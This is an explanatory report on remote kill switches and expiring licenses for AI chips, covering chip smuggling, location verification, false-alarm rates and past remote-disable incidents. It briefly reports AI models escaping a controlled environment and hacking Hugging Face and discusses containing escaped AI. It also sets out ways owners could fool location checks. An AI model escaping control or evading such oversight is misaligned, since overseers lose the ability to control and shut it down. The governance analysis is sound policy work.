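# Remote kill switches and bricking as a way to enforce rules on hardware

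## What a remote kill switch is and what it would enforce

A remote kill switch lets someone other than the user disable a device from a distance. Phone makers use them against thieves, some car lenders use them against borrowers who miss payments, and some manufacturers can use them on machinery they have exported. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have proposed fitting them to AI chips, the data-center processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies use to train and run AI models. The switch would slow or stop a chip that had been smuggled or was running without permission. So far, kill switches for AI chips exist mostly on paper. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates off-switches inside the chip as technically plausible but still without a working prototype.

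A criminal case in New York illustrates the problem. The US Department of Justice (2026), in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, alleges that three people diverted servers containing export-controlled AI chips to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American maker in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be the final user. At least $510 million of them went on to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. Nobody involved had a license to send them there. Thousands of dummy servers were placed in a rented warehouse for auditors to see, and before a government inspection one of the accused and a broker used a hair dryer on labels and serial-number stickers. These are allegations, and one of the three, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, according to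 Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026).

Suppose the allegations are true, and someone in Washington wants the chips to stop working. Prosecutors can go after the sellers, but the chips are in data centers in China, beyond the reach of an American court, and they still run as well as they did when they were new.

### Stopping a model, a data center or a chip

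People use the phrase "AI kill switch" for acts that have little in common. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown (Small Wars Journal, *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, 2026). The models were offline for 18 days, by Rasser's count in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), and the government has since reversed the order. The order stopped the two models because the company complied. It disabled no hardware, so the chips that had served those models could have run something else the same afternoon.

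Cutting a data center's power or network connection is easy if the operator is willing. "You literally unplug a cable," the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026). It is surprisingly hard when the operator is unwilling or out of reach. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of escalating responses to an AI system that has escaped control. The developer watches for trouble, then revokes the system's credentials, then shuts down the model. If that fails, the data center's operator shuts down the facility, network carriers cut its connections, and as a last resort the utility disconnects it from the grid. The paper concludes that American officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough today. Even if they could, the site might keep running on backup power, as data centers that lost their grid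 connection did in two recent events.

Disabling the chip itself requires no help from the developer or the data center. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that controls built into a chip keep working wherever it is and whoever owns it. That is why the idea appeals to people who worry about smuggling. Of the three kinds of shutdown, only a lock in the chip could disable the servers in the New York case.

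A remote kill switch would be much less effective against a runaway model. Locking a chip stops everything running on it, good or bad, but a copy of the model can keep running on any chip that has no kill switch. Colgan and colleagues note that serving a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the places that could host a copy are smaller, more numerous and harder to find than the places that could train one. Kill switches would contain an escaped model only if nearly every suitable chip had one.

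*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji et al., 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), provides a vocabulary for sorting these cases. It distinguishes levels of intervention, from hardware and physical infrastructure to the software and communications through which an AI system acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people with technical control of the switch, who need not be the developer or owner of the technology. Actions at each level can be narrow or broad, and broader actions affect more bystanders. For example, a network-level action can block a single internet address or disconnect many, and an infrastructure-level action can disconnect a single chip or a whole data center.

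From here on, "remote kill switch" means a lock in the device, at the hardware end of that range. This is narrower than disconnecting a chip in CSET's sense, which includes pulling its power cord and so requires control of the building. The lock has to work even when the building belongs to someone hostile. The lock's intervention owner is whoever holds the key.

### What the lock would enforce

Most of the proposals focus first on enforcing export controls. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains why the current controls are easy to evade. A smuggler can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators can take years to expose it. In one reported case, a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data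 center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Officials have no reliable way to see who holds a chip after export, so they restrict sales to whole countries, including sales to harmless buyers.

The alternative is to build enforcement of the conditions of sale into the chip. The chip would need a signed license to run for a set time or a set amount of computation, and would stop when the license expired unless it received a new one. If the chip were found in a country where it wasn't allowed, the issuer would not renew the license. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) calls export enforcement an especially promising near-term use. It argues that the government could allow sales to more buyers because it could act against those who broke the rules.

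The same license could regulate large training runs inside a country. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but regulators depend on the figures those developers report. An H100 working at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, so 10,000 of them would take about a month to reach that threshold. A regulator who licensed the chips a week at a time would have several chances to stop the run before it reached the threshold.

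Sastry and colleagues also discuss chips that would start a workload only when every one of several parties had signed it, which they compare to nuclear weapon locks that require more than one authorized person. A looser version is threshold approval, which makes an order or license valid only if a minimum number of separate key holders sign it, such as three governments out of five. Sastry and colleagues warn that a system that keeps any one party from acting alone also gives great power to every party that can veto.

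The most ambitious use of a kill switch would be to halt AI training, either in an emergency or under a treaty. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches and limits on the connections between chips among the controls that could apply at data centers. CNAS also mentions international agreements as a later use.

A lock that works for one of these purposes might not work for another. Export control requires locks only on exported chips, but those locks must withstand an owner with physical access to the chip and unlimited time. A treaty would require locks on every advanced chip, including those belonging to the governments that signed it. CNAS is fairly hopeful about this because a small number of allied countries make up the supply chain for the best chips, so few would have to agree. Ansari is less hopeful and thinks many states would refuse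 to let anyone hold that much power over their computers. An emergency requires a fast shutdown, which an expiring license may not provide, because a chip with a fresh weekly license can run for another seven days.

### The proposals of 2024 and their return

CNAS introduced the term "on-chip governance mechanisms" in January 2024, along with "operating licenses" that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. The research organization RAND proposed offline licensing, in which AI chips run on expiring licenses that a regulator can deliver without a live network connection. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues from OpenAI, several universities and policy institutes described "hardware-based remote enforcement". They were the most cautious of the three, calling such mechanisms "highly speculative" and offering them as directions for research. They warned that criminals, or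 even an AI system working against its makers, might use the switch to disable computing infrastructure.

Within weeks, the Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) argued that the RAND and CNAS schemes would burden American chipmakers and make their customers fear that the U.S. government could shut down their computers at will. It also argued that American politicians would be outraged if a foreign government did the same to products in the United States.

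Two worries brought the idea back in 2026. The first was that AI systems could get out of control. In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which, according to TechTarget, would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress, and its co-founder Jack Clark suggested mandatory kill switches. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) then returned to the CNAS proposal and presented it as the "ultimate kill switch".

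The other worry was smuggling. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) recounts that in November the Commerce Department blacklisted six Southeast Asian entities along with Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. The Chip Security Act, the bill that addresses smuggling, would require companies to verify where their chips are. Its supporters insist that it rules out a kill switch.

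The two debates both use the phrase "kill switch" but otherwise have little in common. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers who want a kill switch have not made clear what it would shut off. Both camps support the chip lock, though the case for it is much stronger in the smuggling debate.

### From breach to repair

To stop the smuggled chip, somebody has to detect the breach, decide what to do about it, send an order and lock the chip. If the decision was wrong, or the owner corrects the breach, somebody also has to restore the chip.

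Detection could rely on location verification, which checks roughly where a chip is, usually by timing its reply to a trusted server. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away. The server also has to confirm that the right chip replied. It can do this through attestation, in which the chip signs a statement of its identity and firmware that can be checked remotely. Firmware is the low-level software stored on a device that starts it and controls its hardware.

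An official, a court, a manufacturer or a group of key holders under threshold approval decides whether to disable a device. They can send a disabling order, which is a message telling the device to stop, or let an expiring license run out. The choice matters most when the control system cannot reach the chip. A chip that waits for a disabling order is normally fail-open, meaning it keeps running when it cannot be reached, so a smuggler can protect it by disconnecting it from the network. A chip on expiring licenses is fail-closed, meaning it stops. Disconnecting it therefore doesn't help the smuggler, but an honest owner's chip also stops if a renewal fails to arrive.

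Orders and licenses both need a digital signature, or anyone could send them. The sender makes the signature with a secret number called a signing key, and the device accepts only messages signed with that key. In a toy version, the key holder keeps the number 7 secret, and the chip stores two public numbers, 33 and 3. Both sides code the order "stop" as 2. To sign it, the key holder raises 2 to the 7th power, which gives 128, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 29. The chip receives the order and the signature, raises 29 to the 3rd power, which gives 24,389, and divides by 33. The remainder is 2, which matches the order, so the chip stops. If a forger who does not know the 7 guesses a signature of 5, the remainder is 26, and the chip ignores the message. A forger could try every possibility with numbers this small, but real keys of this type are commonly about 600 digits long. A real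 order would also name the chip and include a number that changes every time, so that nobody could record a genuine order and replay it later.

The lock can be mild or severe. Under RAND's scheme, Ansari reports, a chip whose license has run out drops to 1 percent of its performance, so a month's training would take more than eight years. Other designs halt the chip completely until a valid license arrives. In the most severe case, a chip that detects tampering would blow microscopic fuses inside itself and never work again. "Bricking" means making a device useless, and people use the word both for permanent damage and for a lock that whoever controls it can undo.

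Similar locks already exist outside AI. CNAS compares its operating license to the product keys that unlock commercial software. Those keys are a form of digital rights management (DRM), technical locks that limit what a buyer can do with a product or a copy of a work. Buyers have sometimes lost the use of such products because the seller switched off a server, and the owner of a wrongly locked chip would be in a similar position. To restore the chip, someone who still had the signing key would have to confirm the mistake and sign a new license.

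## Detecting a breach, and how often the alarm would be wrong

Before anyone signs a disabling order, there has to be some evidence that a chip is in the wrong place or the wrong hands. The chip might fail a location check, or it might fail attestation because someone has altered its firmware or it can't prove its identity. Its owner might miss an inspection, or somebody might report the chip stolen.

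A theft report from the owner is good evidence, because the owner is asking for their own property to be disabled. Such reports don't help detect diversion, because a company that has secretly resold its chips to China won't report them missing. Inspections can catch diversion. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate on-site visits as highly effective but too costly for routine use. A determined smuggler may also fool the inspectors. In the New York case, one of the accused allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm at an inspection of the dummy servers.

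A cheaper option is the random return request. The owner gets a day or two to ship one particular chip, chosen by serial number, to a nearby US embassy or consulate, where staff examine it and send it back. A chip already in China would probably miss the deadline. But even this takes trained staff and secure storage, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, is short of money. Location verification appeals to officials because a server can check a very large number of chips without anyone traveling.

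### From a signed answer to a distance

The check starts with a landmark, a trusted server in a known place. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe the exchange in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, typically a random number. The chip signs it with a private key stored inside the chip and sends the result back. The landmark checks the signature to confirm that this chip answered, and measures how long the answer took. Since the landmark can do all the timing, the owner gains nothing by tampering with the chip's clock.

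A ten-millisecond round trip sets a maximum distance of 1,500 kilometers if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. Internet traffic mostly goes through optical fiber, where signals travel at about two-thirds of that speed, or 200 kilometers per millisecond, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 kilometers. But the owner might have a faster route than fiber, such as a laser link through a satellite, and in that case only the 1,500-kilometer limit is safe to use.

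*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives an example with real network timings. A Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The signal takes 4.665 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 933 kilometers of Osaka and can't be in China. If the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds each way and the limit grows to 4,848 kilometers, a radius that covers all of Japan and most of China. The check can then no longer rule out China, but it doesn't show that the chip is there.

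The result also depends heavily on the assumed signal speed. If the check uses the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit for the Tokyo chip becomes about 1,400 kilometers, which reaches into northeastern China, so the chip fails even if it never left Tokyo. Based on some rough experiments, IAPS expects that checks this strict would often fail chips that are where they should be, perhaps more than half the time. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem for this chip, but somebody has to pay for landmarks and guard them.

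Several landmarks can locate a chip more precisely than one, because the chip has to lie where all their circles overlap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an implementation memo that shares the IAPS report's title, suggests that each landmark take about 20 measurements and keep the fastest, since congestion can only add time. The landmarks would also measure the delays to one another, to learn how delay relates to distance on the real internet. Those measurements would give a curve showing the greatest likely distance for each delay, with about 95 percent of the measurements falling under it. The other 5 percent come from machines farther away than the curve allows, so calibration makes the system more precise but means it will sometimes place a chip too close.

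The memo cites research that located machines in Europe to within about 100 kilometers using 80 landmarks. That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not Gdańsk in Poland from Kaliningrad in Russia, which are about 100 kilometers apart.

### Why a slow answer proves nothing

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS describes a packet from Moscow to New York that went through St. Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, and covered 11,050 kilometers instead of 7,500. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart. No two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 kilometers apart, so if the round trip takes over 200 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere on the planet.

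An owner can also delay the answer by holding it back or sending it by a longer route. O'Gara and colleagues aren't very worried about this, because regulators could "assume the worst" and treat any chip that they can't place outside a restricted country as if it were inside one. Under that rule an owner gains nothing by delaying the answer, but every legitimate chip with a poor connection also fails the check.

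Speeding up the answer is harder but possible. The owner could rent dark fiber, which is spare cable that carries no other traffic and avoids the usual detours. IAPS estimates that a line from Kaliningrad to Gdańsk would rent for between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. A reply over dark fiber still can't beat the 200-kilometer limit, but it can arrive sooner than a curve drawn from ordinary internet traffic would predict. The owner could also extract the chip's private key and load it into a device in a permitted country, which would answer promptly in place of the smuggled chip. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by its physical quirks instead of a stored key. In small tests, the method recognized chips with up to 100 percent accuracy.

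Leaving the chip offline is easier for a smuggler than any of these. As Avellar and Grunewald point out, the check only begins to work once someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so it can't detect chips on a ship or in a warehouse. To catch smugglers at all, the system therefore has to treat prolonged silence as a failure, but many legitimate chips are silent too. Some are in storage, and others run in data centers that their owners keep off the internet for security. Chips also break. In a study of 1,056 data-center chips at an American supercomputing center, staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, about 4,500 chips in a population of a million would drop out each year for innocent reasons.

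### Nvidia's software and the argument over feasibility

Developers have already built a rudimentary version of the location check for the H100. The demonstration ran on servers from Google's commercial cloud, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, which suggests that landmark servers need not be purpose-built. Google also tracks the location of its own AI chips, according to two sources in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), but this is easier because Google has no reason to falsify their location.

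In December 2025, Reuters reported in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in, using the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. Nvidia describes the product as a way for data-center operators to monitor their own chips, and customers choose whether to install it. The software can read data from a chip but can't change how the chip runs, and Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switches. Converge Digest (2026) reported that Nvidia released the service, called Fleet Intelligence, in May 2026, free to its data-center customers.

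The service has an obvious gap as a tool against smuggling, because no smuggler would install it. It would also be a poor basis for a rule that every chip must attest. Nvidia's installation guide, *RPM Installation*, limits the service's attestation to the Blackwell generation and newer. The H100 is older, so a regulator who treated missing attestation as a breach would flag every H100.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, publicly opposed the Chip Security Act for requiring "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms on chips (*SIA Statement on Chip Security Act*, 2026). In November, Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who co-sponsors the bill and has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia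 Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine, as Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) also recounts.

Foster's story is one sponsor's memory of private conversations, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the software Nvidia has released. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

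Money is probably not the obstacle. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a few dozen landmarks would be enough and that the whole system would cost less than $1 million over several years. Avellar and Grunewald now give a higher figure, up to $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, which is still very little for a company of Nvidia's size. They include the check among methods that could be ready in about a year, whereas *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a timeline of two to four years and describes the check's precision as relatively low. Ansari rates software versions as near-term but says that versions able to resist serious tampering still need research.

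The two sides seem to be talking about different systems. Software already exists that tells a cooperative customer roughly where its chips are. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a compulsory check that works on millions of chips, resists cheating by their owners, and rarely flags owners who comply. O'Gara and colleagues list both the scale and the rate of false alarms among their open questions.

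### Counting the false alarms

As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000,000 chips in the world and smugglers have diverted 1 percent of them. The check flags 95 percent of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 1 percent of the legitimate ones. It would therefore flag 9,500 diverted chips and 9,900 legitimate ones, so just over half of its alarms would be wrong.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
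|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Legitimate | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| Total | 19,400 | 980,600 | 1,000,000 |

More than half of the flagged chips are legitimate. The check rarely flags a legitimate chip, but there are 99 legitimate chips for every diverted one. If smuggling were rarer, with only 0.1 percent of chips diverted, the same check would produce 950 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so about ten out of eleven alarms would be wrong.

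These alarms would be very useful to an inspector. An inspector who visited chips at random would find one diverted chip in every hundred, while one who visited only flagged chips would find one in about every two. Only about one in 2,000 of the chips that passed is diverted, so the inspector can safely leave those for later. Tim Fist, a former engineer and the director of emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, described this use to Reuters. He said that BIS currently has no idea which exported chips to look at first, and that location checks would separate those that are probably fine from those that "warrant further investigation". But an automatic lock that acted on the same alarms would shut down 9,900 legitimate chips to stop 9,500 diverted ones.

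Repeating the check can make matters worse or better, depending on what counts as a failure. Suppose a much more accurate check wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of legitimate chips each week. The chance that a chip gets through a year without a false alarm is 0.999^52, or about 95 percent. The other 5 percent, about 50,000 of the 990,000 legitimate chips, would trip the alarm at least once. If one failure were enough to lock a chip, a regulator would wrongly lock almost a thousand a week.

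Alternatively, the regulator could wait for several failures in a row. At the original 1 percent error rate, a legitimate chip would have a one-in-a-million chance of failing three times in a row, so there would be about one false alarm in the whole population. The check would still catch about 86 percent of the diverted chips. The implementation memo *Location Verification for AI Chips* similarly recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only when suspicious readings persist.

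The calculation is too optimistic, however, because it assumes that each failure is independent of the last. That may be reasonable for temporary congestion, but not for a data center that has no internet connection or whose provider always routes traffic through another country, because its chips will fail every time for the same reason. In the worst case, all 9,900 false alarms are of this kind and repeating the test removes none of them. False alarms would also tend to occur together, since chips in the same building share a connection. Wrongful locks would then disable whole data centers, which would be harder to tolerate than losing single chips in scattered locations.

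### Between an alarm and a lock

A different kind of evidence helps more than repeating the same test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that BIS asked for every flagged chip to be returned, and that 95 percent of the diverted chips and 2 percent of the legitimate ones failed to arrive, the latter because of mix-ups or late deliveries. That would leave 9,025 diverted chips and 198 legitimate ones under suspicion, so an accusation would be right about 98 percent of the time. In practice BIS would request only a few chips from each site, because 19,400 parcels would be a burden for an embassy.

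The easiest first response to an alarm is to take another measurement from a closer landmark, which would clear the chip in Tokyo. Someone can then ask the owner, who may have a repair record or a new network provider that explains the alarm. If the explanation is poor, an auditor can issue a return request or direct staff around the building by live video, choosing which racks they open. Avellar and Grunewald recommend layered checks like these, with site visits reserved for high-risk exports and anomalies that remain unexplained.

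Restricting the chip comes later. IAPS mentions slowing the connections between chips until the owner resolves the issue, which would hamper a large training run but leave the chips usable for smaller jobs. A complete lock is the last step, and the memo would permit automatic throttling or deactivation only after the system's accuracy and security had been thoroughly validated.

Acting slowly on an alarm lets a diverted chip keep running. That is probably tolerable for export control, because the chip may already have been running for months and the evidence should become strong within a few weeks. A smuggler in China can't produce the chip at an embassy or show an auditor around the data center in Malaysia where it is supposed to be.

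Expiring licenses are hard to combine with this gradual approach. If the issuer renews licenses only for chips that pass their checks, a chip that fails one will stop working when its current license runs out, even if the evidence against it is weak. To avoid that, the issuer would have to keep renewing the licenses of chips under investigation, including some that it strongly suspects are in China.

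## How the order to stop reaches the device

An authority can stop a chip remotely by sending a disabling order, letting a license expire, or refusing permission to run when the device checks in with a server at regular intervals. The chip may be in a building whose owner wants it to keep running. These methods work much the same when the owner is honest and the network is working, but they differ when no message gets through.

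### Sending a disabling order

A device runs normally until it receives a validly signed order, and may then shut down within seconds. This causes honest owners very little disruption, because if the authority's server fails, no orders go out and no devices stop. If the authority closes down, its devices keep running indefinitely.

An order sent over a network is easy to block, since an owner can unplug the cable or filter out messages from the authority's address. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, concludes that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are offline, physically shielded and in an unknown place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes a guard device to control what each AI chip may do, argues that a license requirement is the only reliable remote off-switch, because the owner ultimately controls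 what information reaches the device. This seems right for smuggled chips. But in a data center that wants to obey, nobody is trying to block the order, and it works faster than waiting for a license to run out.

### Checking in with a server

In a check-in design, the device periodically contacts a server, identifies itself and requests permission to run, which the server grants or denies. Most company networks would block a disabling order sent unprompted from outside, but they let their own machines make outgoing connections, so the device can still check in and receive the server's answer.

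The designer has to decide what the device does when it gets no reply from the server. A fail-open device keeps running, so a server failure doesn't disable it, but its owner can also avoid a stop order by disconnecting it. A fail-closed device stops, perhaps after several missed replies, whether its owner disconnected it on purpose or followed the rules and lost the connection. If the officials in charge stop giving instructions but their server stays up, the server keeps sending the answers it has on file, and both kinds of device keep running.

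Bitmain, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's bitcoin-mining equipment, built a check-in of this kind into its Antminers without telling customers. Antminers are computers that do only the repetitive calculations for which the Bitcoin network pays. In April 2017 an anonymous researcher drew attention to the check-in code in their firmware, which was soon nicknamed "Antbleed". According to Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitmain Can Remotely Shut Down Your Antminer (and Everyone Else's)*, an Antminer contacted an internet address owned by Bitmain whenever it came online, and again every one to eleven minutes. If a server responded, the machine would report its serial number and network addresses, which Bitmain could have matched to its sales records. The server would then reply "true" to let the machine continue, or "false" to make it print "Stop mining!!!" and stop. The researcher confirmed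 on a real Antminer that the "false" reply stopped it.

Bitmain could have switched off a competitor's machines. Because the machine did not check who had sent the reply, anyone able to pose as Bitmain's server, such as an internet provider, could have done the same. A digital signature would have prevented outsiders from forging a reply of "false", but Bitmain could still have sent one.

Nobody knew exactly how many machines were affected. The code dated from July 2016, so it was probably on every Antminer shipped after that and on older ones whose owners had updated them. The researcher guessed from Bitmain's market share that these machines supplied at least half of the Bitcoin network's computing power. Brave New Coin's *Antbleed exposes 70 percent of bitcoin miners to attack* gave a higher figure.

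When the story broke, there was no server at the Bitmain address that Antminers tried to contact. This didn't stop any of them from mining, because the check was fail-open, meaning that it let a machine keep running if it got no reply.

Bitmain's explanation changed a little over time. A representative first told Bitcoin Magazine that the feature let owners control their own machines and gave Bitmain no control over machines it didn't own. This is hard to reconcile with code that took its instructions from Bitmain's address. In a longer statement, Bitmain said that the feature was meant to help owners shut down stolen machines. Hosting companies, which run machines on behalf of their owners, had withheld about 1,000 Antminers from a customer in Shenyang in 2014 and about 2,000 from one in Georgia in 2015. Bitmain said that it had never finished the feature, had shut down the test server in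 December 2016, and had left the code in by mistake. It apologized for weakening its customers' security and released new firmware that removed the code from the five affected models. It promised that any future version of the feature would be off by default and would let customers use their own server.

The statement also offered owners a quick fix. They could add one line to a settings file so that the machine looked for Bitmain's server at the machine's own address, found nothing there, and kept mining. But a hosting company that had seized a customer's Antminers could have added the same line. Even a finished version of the feature would have worked only against thieves who hadn't heard of it, unless Bitmain had made it fail-closed, so that a machine stopped mining when it couldn't reach the server.

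The code still causes Bitmain trouble in Washington. In July 2025 the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) warned about Chinese-owned bitcoin mines near American military sites and power grids. It said that staff in China could remotely control the roughly 10,000 Bitmain machines at each site. It cited a 2023 newspaper article that referred to the 2017 discovery, so its evidence doesn't show that newer machines have the same weakness. The committee nevertheless directed intelligence agencies to help law enforcement shut down any Chinese mining operations that threatened national security. The committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* says the executive branch must comply with the report's directions.

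That November, The Block's *US probes Chinese bitcoin-mining machine giant Bitmain over national security concerns* (2025) relayed a Bloomberg report on "Operation Red Sunset", an investigation led by the Department of Homeland Security into whether the machines could be used to spy or to sabotage the grid. Investigators had intercepted imported machines, taken them apart and tested their chips and code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Homeland Security thinks Chinese firm's Bitcoin mining chips could be used*. Bitmain denied that it could control the machines remotely and called the allegations "unequivocally false".

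### When the server is up but wrong

A fail-open check-in protects honest owners when the server is down, but not when a working server gives the wrong answer. In August 2007, the servers for Windows Genuine Advantage, Microsoft's program for checking whether a copy of Windows was legitimate, began rejecting some users' legitimate copies. Microsoft's *So what happened?* explains that staff had accidentally put unreleased code on live servers that lacked a recent upgrade to the way they handled product keys.

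The fault lasted almost 20 hours, from about 3:30 on Friday afternoon, Pacific time, until about 11:15 the next morning. Microsoft's *Windows Genuine Advantage (WGA)* (2007) reports that it affected fewer than 12,000 computers worldwide. They lost some visual effects, a feature that sped up the machine, optional updates and part of their protection against spyware. Their desktops also displayed a message that their copy of Windows was not genuine. The computers still worked and received critical security updates.

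Microsoft had planned for an outage. "If our servers are down, your system will pass validation every time," the employee wrote. But this time the servers were up and running faulty code. Staff removed the code within half an hour, which fixed the separate service that activates new copies of Windows. They assumed that this had also fixed the checks on existing copies, and they lacked the monitoring to see that it hadn't. One reader asked underneath the post why Microsoft hadn't cut the servers off from the network while it repaired them. Every copy of Windows would then have passed.

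Another reader, a software consultant in Germany, described accusing their son and their daughter's friend of stealing the license key. The consultant then spent two hours on the phone and online looking for help, but nobody they spoke to knew about the fault. Repairing the servers didn't clear the affected computers, because each had to pass a new check first. After a similar fault described in Microsoft's *WGA service outage*, owners first had to delete a file from their computers.

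Microsoft's penalty for failing the check was mild, so the episode was mostly an embarrassment. If an AI chip shut down completely after the same wrong result, its owner couldn't use it for most of a day.

### Letting a license run out

With an expiring license, the authority doesn't have to get a message to a hostile owner. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version. The owner collects the chips' identity numbers and sends them to the regulator, by email if necessary. If the regulator approves, it signs a small file for each chip, stating how many clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock) the chip may run. The owner loads the files, and each chip counts down its allowance and halts at zero unless it has another license stored.

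Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 cycles. On a chip that runs 1.7 billion cycles a second, the license would last about 588,000 seconds, or just under seven days.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that someone could carry the licenses into an offline data center on a physical drive. Disconnecting a device from the network therefore keeps it running only until the licenses the owner already holds expire.

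Expiring licenses make honest owners depend on the authority in a way that disabling orders don't, because every chip eventually stops if nobody signs new licenses. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want this because a regulator could then pause AI training by declining to renew. But a regulator might also stop signing because of a budget dispute or a war. Petrie warns that, in the worst case, an attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would disable the chips permanently, so the authority should keep encrypted backups in several places.

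| | Owner unplugs the network | Authority's server fails | Authority falls silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling order | Keeps running | Keeps running | Keeps running |
| Check-in, fail-open | Keeps running | Keeps running | Keeps running |
| Check-in, fail-closed | Stops | Stops | Runs while the server still says yes |
| Expiring license | Stops at expiry unless licenses arrive another way | Stops at expiry unless licenses arrive another way | Stops at expiry |

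The last entry applies when a person has to approve each renewal. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that approval could be automatic in normal times. Chips would then keep running if the officials stopped paying attention, and would stop only if the officials told the server to refuse or the server failed.

A designer can reduce the effect of a missed license renewal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests always allowing a basic set of safe activities without a license. This would keep an honest owner's less sensitive work going during an outage, but it would also let a smuggler do the same kind of work.

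Power cuts also cause problems. In Petrie's firmware design, a chip that loses power loses the rest of its current license, though it can start on the next one if the owner has stored several. In Petrie's later hardware design, the allowance resets to zero at every start, and the chip has to send out a new random number and wait for a license made for that number. This prevents owners from reusing old licenses, but it also means that someone at an offline data center has to carry the number out on a drive and bring the license back. If a storm cut off a site's power and internet connection together, all its chips would be stuck until somebody restored contact, however long their licenses had been.

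### How long a license should last

O'Gara and colleagues list the size of a license as an open question. The answer depends partly on how long the license server might be down. Suppose each license lasts L days, chips renew only when their licenses expire, and the expiry dates are evenly spread. Then 1/L of the licenses expire each day, and if the server is down for D days, D/L of the chips stop at some point, up to a maximum of 100 percent.

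With 100,000 chips and 30-day licenses, about 3,333 licenses expire each day, so a three-day outage stops 10,000 chips. They lose an average of a day and a half each, because the first to expire lose three days and the last lose almost nothing. With one-day licenses, the same outage stops all 100,000 chips for an average of two and a half days each.

Expiry dates might not be evenly spread. If a company switched on 10,000 chips on the same morning, their licenses would all expire together. A three-day outage would then have a one-in-ten chance of stopping all 10,000 chips, and would otherwise stop none. The issuer could avoid this by giving the first licenses different lengths.

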